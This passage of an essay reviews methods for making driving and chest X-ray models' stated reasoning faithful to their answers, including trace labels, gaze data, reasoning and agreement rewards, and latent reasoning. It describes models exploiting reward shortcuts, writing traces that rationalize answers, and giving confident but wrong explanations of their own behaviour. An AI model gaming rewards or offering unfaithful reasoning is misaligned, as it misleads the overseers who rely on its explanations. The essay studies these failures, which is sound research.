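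These explanations were heatmaps laid over the X-ray, not written reasoning. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, with heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The heatmaps therefore seem to have shown fairly faithfully what the model was using, but most clinicians either missed the problem or didn't act on it. This seems to be the reverse of Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlights, which helped users without being faithful. Clinicians might have found it easier to reject a written reason such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80", but only a model whose written reasoning was faithful would produce it.

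## Attempts to make the answer depend on the trace

Developers have changed the labels a model imitates, the rewards it gets, the training objective, and the medium it reasons in. Most report that answers improved, or that the reasoning text and the answer agreed more often. Of the groups discussed here, only one, in 2022, gave its model misleading reasoning and measured how much accuracy fell.

### Better labels for driving

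NVIDIA's developers began with the training text. *Alpamayo-R1* lists three faults in earlier driving traces. Some are too vague to identify what the car did, such as "Please be cautious." Some cite things with no bearing on the decision, such as sunny weather or a wide road. Others cite causes that lie in the future, because the annotators watched the whole clip. The developers' replacement, the Chain of Causation, is a procedure for writing traces:

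1. Software picks clips in which the driver responds to something or prepares a maneuver. Each clip gets a keyframe, usually half a second before the car's behavior changes.
2. An annotator watches only the two seconds before the keyframe and lists anything that might affect the next decision, such as a pedestrian at a crossing.
3. The annotator watches the next six seconds, discards the clip if the driving is unsafe, and picks the driver's first decision from a fixed list of 15. They may pick one decision about speed and one about steering.
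4. They write a short explanation that names the decision and cites only causes from step 2, plus the route or traffic rules where these matter. They must prefer the immediate cause, so a car third in line at a red light stops because of the car ahead.

A second person checks each of these traces, but people labeled or verified only about a tenth of the data. Models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest in the same order, with the recorded path as part of their input. GPT-5 also judged a sample of the results and scored them 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form traces. Its verdicts matched people's 92% of the time, but it was partly grading the kind of text it had helped write.

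The procedure removes future causes, but the traces are still answer-conditioned. An annotator who listed a cyclist and a parked van in step 2 will cite whichever fits the turn they see in step 3. Like Peng and colleagues' outlines, the rules limit how the answer shapes the trace, but the writer still sees the answer.

The developers measured the effect on driving by having models propose six paths and recording how far the closest one was from the human driver's path.

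| Training text | Ordinary clips, 3-billion-parameter model | Difficult clips, 0.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.976 m | 0.994 m |
| Named movements, then path | 0.927 m | 0.928 m |
| Chain of Causation, then path | 0.908 m | 0.868 m |

Naming the movements ("gentle decelerate", "steer left") without reasons produced at least half of the improvement in both columns. In one other comparison, with the smaller model on ordinary clips, naming them made the paths slightly worse. No version was trained on free-form traces, so these results can't show that fixing the three faults improved the driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the model with reasoning left the road in 11% of cases and the path-only model in 17%.

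Besides labor, the reasoning takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needs for each plan. The developers measured accuracy but did not test whether the plan depended on the reasoning. When other researchers later deleted the released model's reasoning sentence, its planned path changed only slightly.

### Recording where radiologists look

In *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a model, GazeX, on the eye movements of five radiologists who described chest X-rays as they read them. Eye-tracking picks up the fast movements that CheXthought's cursor tracks miss. GazeX learned to link each finding to the area where the radiologist had looked and to follow the radiologist's viewing order.

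When given the correct findings, GazeX predicted gaze positions that correlated with the radiologists' at about 0.63 horizontally and vertically. Its base model, after training on boxes around the same areas, reached 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically. GazeX's reports also became less accurate when the researchers removed any of the three parts of the model that handle gaze.

These results measure accuracy and resemblance to radiologists. A model may learn to draw the right gaze track while basing its diagnosis on another part of the image. In CheXthought, adding marked regions raised accuracy without bringing the model's estimated focus closer to the radiologists' marks. One could test whether GazeX relies on the area it points to by blacking out that area, then an equally large area elsewhere, and comparing the effects on its diagnosis, but Lee and colleagues report no such test.

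Gaze data requires special equipment and radiologists' time, and GazeX works only on chest X-rays. The researchers have not yet tested whether GazeX makes radiologists faster or more accurate.

### Rewarding the text alone

Reinforcement learning can reward the trace directly. Suppose a grader gives each trace $R$ a score $r(R)$ without considering the answer $A$. For an input $X$, the model's expected reward is

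$$\sum_{R,A} \pi_\theta(R \mid X)\,\pi_\theta(A \mid X, R)\,r(R) = \sum_R \pi_\theta(R \mid X)\,r(R).$$

The probabilities of the possible answers add up to 1 for every trace, so the term that links the answer to the trace drops out. The model can increase its reward by writing a better trace, but the reward is the same whether or not the answer follows from that trace.

NVIDIA tested such a reward on a small version of Alpamayo-R1. A large reasoning model graded each trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference trace. NVIDIA then added a reward for agreement between the trace and the path, and finally one for safety.

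| Rewards after imitation training | Grade for reasoning | Agreement of text and path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

With the reasoning reward alone, the traces looked much better but became a worse guide to where the car would go. The formula explains why this reward didn't encourage agreement between the trace and the path, but not why agreement fell. It may have fallen because the same network produces both the text and the path, so training one can disturb the other.

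### Rewarding agreement between text and path

To score agreement, software converts the planned path into standard movements and compares them with the movements described in the text. The model gets a reward of 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise. This reward involves the path, but it forces the path to depend on the text only in some situations.

Suppose a model sees a stopped truck and writes "nudge left" in half its attempts and "nudge right" in the rest. A path planned without the text can match it only half the time, so the model must use the text to earn the full reward. If the model always writes "nudge left" for this truck, a path planned from the images alone can match every time. Training can therefore raise agreement by making the path follow the text or by making the text easier to predict from the scene, and the agreement score is the same in both cases. Alpamayo-1.5,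 whose training included a reward for agreement, responds to edits more than Alpamayo-R1 but still moves to the stated side only about half the time.

*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to drive through roadworks. The model writes its reasons, declares a steering action and then gives a path. The reinforcement learning reward depended only on whether the path matched the declared action and whether the output was correctly formatted. The match rate rose from 80.2% before reinforcement learning to 100% afterwards. The average path error also fell, from 11.01 to 10.68 pixels, and the share of paths that hit an obstacle fell from 11.49% to 7.03%.

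The reward didn't depend on accuracy, so a model that always declared "go straight" and drove straight would have earned the full reward. The improvement suggests that the declared actions were often better than the paths, as Wagner and colleagues found for most of the models they tested.

Most of the 9.0% improvement that Jiang and colleagues credit to reasoning came when they added the declared action, which is a label for the steering. Training on paths alone gave an error of 12.10 pixels. Adding reasons reduced it to 11.87, and adding the declared action reduced it further to 11.01.

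Their labels were also made with knowledge of the answer. They hid later video frames from the language model that identified causes, so that it couldn't work backwards from the outcome, but they gave it the driver's decision and a list of objects sorted by whether each lay on the path the car later took. They didn't edit the trained model's traces, so the perfect agreement may come from the images.

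### Checking a radiology trace

In radiology, *RadHiera* (2025) rewards agreement between a report's findings and its impression. Software extracts the diagnoses from each section, and the model gets the reward only if every diagnosis in the impression also appears in the findings. For example, a report gets 1 if both sections list only fluid around the lungs, but 0 if the impression also lists pneumonia.

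A model that has already settled on pneumonia can earn the reward by writing "pneumonia" in both the findings and the impression. The rule may also penalize good reasoning, because it favors findings that repeat the conclusion over findings that support it. For example, a radiologist might describe a solid patch in a feverish patient's lung under findings and conclude only in the impression that the patient has pneumonia.

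*Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra, 2026) checks the trace against the X-ray instead. The model lists parts of the chest, draws a box around each and describes what it finds there, then writes a report. The location reward is the average overlap between its boxes and the reference boxes (the shared area divided by the combined area). The findings reward compares each description with a phrase from the radiologist's report.

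Each of these rewards allowed a shortcut when used alone. The model trained with only the location reward drew accurate boxes but gave different regions identical findings. Using only the findings reward let it earn credit for a correct description attached to the wrong region. The researchers therefore combined the two, counting a description only if its box overlapped the reference by more than 25%. The table gives scores for the reports' clinical content from runs on a quarter of the data.

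| Reward on the trace | RadGraph-F1 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 21.18 |
| Location only | 20.68 |
| Findings only | 20.27 |
| Both, with findings counted only in correctly located regions | 23.73 |

Using either reward alone was slightly worse than using neither. The need for the 25% condition is less certain, because the paper reports identical scores for the findings reward alone and for both rewards without the condition, and these may come from the same run. Raising the threshold to 50% also removed the benefit.

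Musinguzi and colleagues argue that the model reasons from its list because its reports combine separate entries. For instance, it writes "bilateral pleural effusions" after listing fluid on the left and on the right. But a model that sees fluid on both sides of the image could write the same phrase without using the list. Deleting the right-hand entry and checking whether "bilateral" disappears would show whether the model uses the list. They measured the quality of the reports but didn't run this test.

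The method also needs boxes marking each part of the chest, which developers have for chest X-rays but not for most other scans. Reinforcement learning took 35 hours on eight high-end processors, compared with 4.5 hours for the two imitation stages before it.

### An objective that penalizes ignoring the reasoning

*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses the training objective to make the answer depend on the trace. A language model with 20 billion parameters writes a short argument for each answer option without being told which is right. A much smaller model then reads the question and the arguments and scores the options.

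During training, the researchers also damage the arguments, either by hiding them or by replacing 30% of their words at random, and teach the small model to be less confident when they do. For an intact argument, the target $Q$ puts all the probability on the right option. For a damaged one, the target is

$$Q' = (1-\epsilon)\,Q + \epsilon\,U,$$

where $U$ spreads the probability evenly over the options and $\epsilon$ sets how much doubt to teach. With five options and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the target for the right option falls from 1 to 0.6, and each of the others rises to 0.1.

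Ordinary imitation training may not penalize a model for ignoring its trace. Here, the confidence targets differ for intact and damaged arguments, so a model that ignores the arguments can't match both, because it is equally confident in either case.

Wang and colleagues then tested directly how much the small model depends on the arguments. They gave it arguments written for a different question and measured how many points of accuracy it lost. The comparison includes an older method that randomly omits the question during training, so that the model has to rely on the arguments.

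| Training method | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | Loss with wrong arguments | Accuracy, OpenBookQA | Loss with wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.48% | 0.88 | 56.65% | 0.35 |
| Question sometimes omitted | 59.64% | 2.06 | 57.55% | 0.55 |
| PINTO | 61.67% | 2.62 | 58.85% | 1.55 |

PINTO made the answers three to four times as sensitive to the arguments, and slightly more accurate. The dependence was still weak. A model that relied mainly on its arguments should have lost far more than 2.62 points when given arguments about another question. One likely reason is that random words are easy to spot, so the model can learn to discount garbled text without learning to use the meaning of intact text. The method also has to generate a separate argument for every option.

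A stricter remedy, similar to omitting the question, would be to hide the X-ray once the model has written its trace, so that the answer has to come from the text. The model would then lose anything the text left out, which could reduce accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, omitting the question cut accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 57.11% to 51.45%, which is close to guessing. Even with the X-ray hidden, the text could state an answer that the model had already reached from the image.

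### Rewarding honest explanations

Cheah and colleagues trained for disclosure instead of dependence. Their models answer first and explain afterwards, so the explanation can't have produced the answer.

The training inserts a word or phrase into a question and checks whether the model's answer changes. In one example, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The model might answer "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" when "secretly" is inserted before "stayed late". An explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions the insertion when the answer changed, or leaves it out when the answer didn't change, and 0 otherwise. The answer changes in half of the training examples, so a model that always mentions the insertion gets only half the possible reward.

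For inserted single words, the correlation between influence and mention reached 0.54 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 in Qwen3-8B. (The figures for inserted opinions, such as a teacher's view of the answer, are harder to use because the paper prints the same ones for supervised and reinforcement training.) Training on single words transferred poorly to other influences. Llama scored only 0.18 on disclosing opinions, and Qwen showed no transfer. A hospital that wanted a model to admit relying on chest tubes would probably have to suspect the problem beforehand and train the model on chest tubes.

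The explanations also became shorter, particularly when the model judged that the insertion hadn't mattered. The researchers determined each insertion's influence only once, using the original model, so some labels may no longer have been true of the model they were training.

Training can also reward an explanation for how well it helps an outside observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs, as *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes. If a model's explanation is that it refuses any request containing the word "bomb", the observer can check whether it does. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies this kind of training to traces.

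*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used such predictions to test two models trained to explain their behavior. Their explanations helped weaker observers but made stronger ones less accurate than they were with no explanation. The models had learned to make confident, specific claims about what would change their behavior, and these claims were often wrong. Before this training, the models' explanations hadn't helped any observers.

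### Training without human reasoning

Developers can keep a model from imitating rationalizations by giving it no reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, by rewarding correct answers without first showing the model worked examples. DeepSeek argued that training on human traces would keep the model from finding better ways to reason than humans use. But R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek first trained R1 on a small set of readable examples.

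Outcome rewards, like rejection sampling, can favor a useful trace only if the model's answer already depends on it.

Some developers of driving models have entirely replaced written reasoning with latent reasoning, in which a model does its intermediate work in internal vectors instead of words. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes methods that start from written steps and gradually remove or replace them during training. Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built LCDrive, a model that never reasons in words. It proposes one second of driving, predicts where nearby road users will be, proposes the next second, and so on for five seconds. It does this twice before choosing a path.

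This training doesn't require people to explain anything. An earlier version of the model supplies the proposals, and recordings supply the later positions of the other road users. Reinforcement learning then rewards paths close to the human driver's. But the other road users in the recordings can't react to a proposal. If the model proposes pulling out in front of a truck, the training data show the truck carrying on as it did when the car stayed put.

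LCDrive's average path error was 1.63 meters, compared with 1.76 for a model without reasoning and 1.65 for one that reasoned in text. The comparison with the text model is imperfect because that model had the advantage of far more training data but the disadvantage of no reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues write that LCDrive had a lower error in every type of scene, but in their table the text model had the lower error in 9 of 15, including scenes where another car cut in.

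They didn't edit the reasoning to see whether the path would change. The closest evidence comes from versions that received other road users' true positions instead of predicted ones. The error was 1.39 meters with past positions only, and 1.27 meters after adding proposals and future positions. The path therefore seems to depend on what the vectors contain.

Latent reasoning also needs supervision. *LaST-VLA* (2026) reports that planning got worse when the developers left the vectors unsupervised, and LCDrive's training needs the position of every nearby road user.

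The biggest drawback is that people can't read most of the reasoning. LCDrive writes its proposals in the same code as its final path, so an engineer could plot them on a map. Its predictions about traffic can't be translated this way, and Tan and colleagues had to illustrate them using the version that received the true positions. After a crash, the engineer could see which paths LCDrive had proposed but not what it had predicted the other cars would do.
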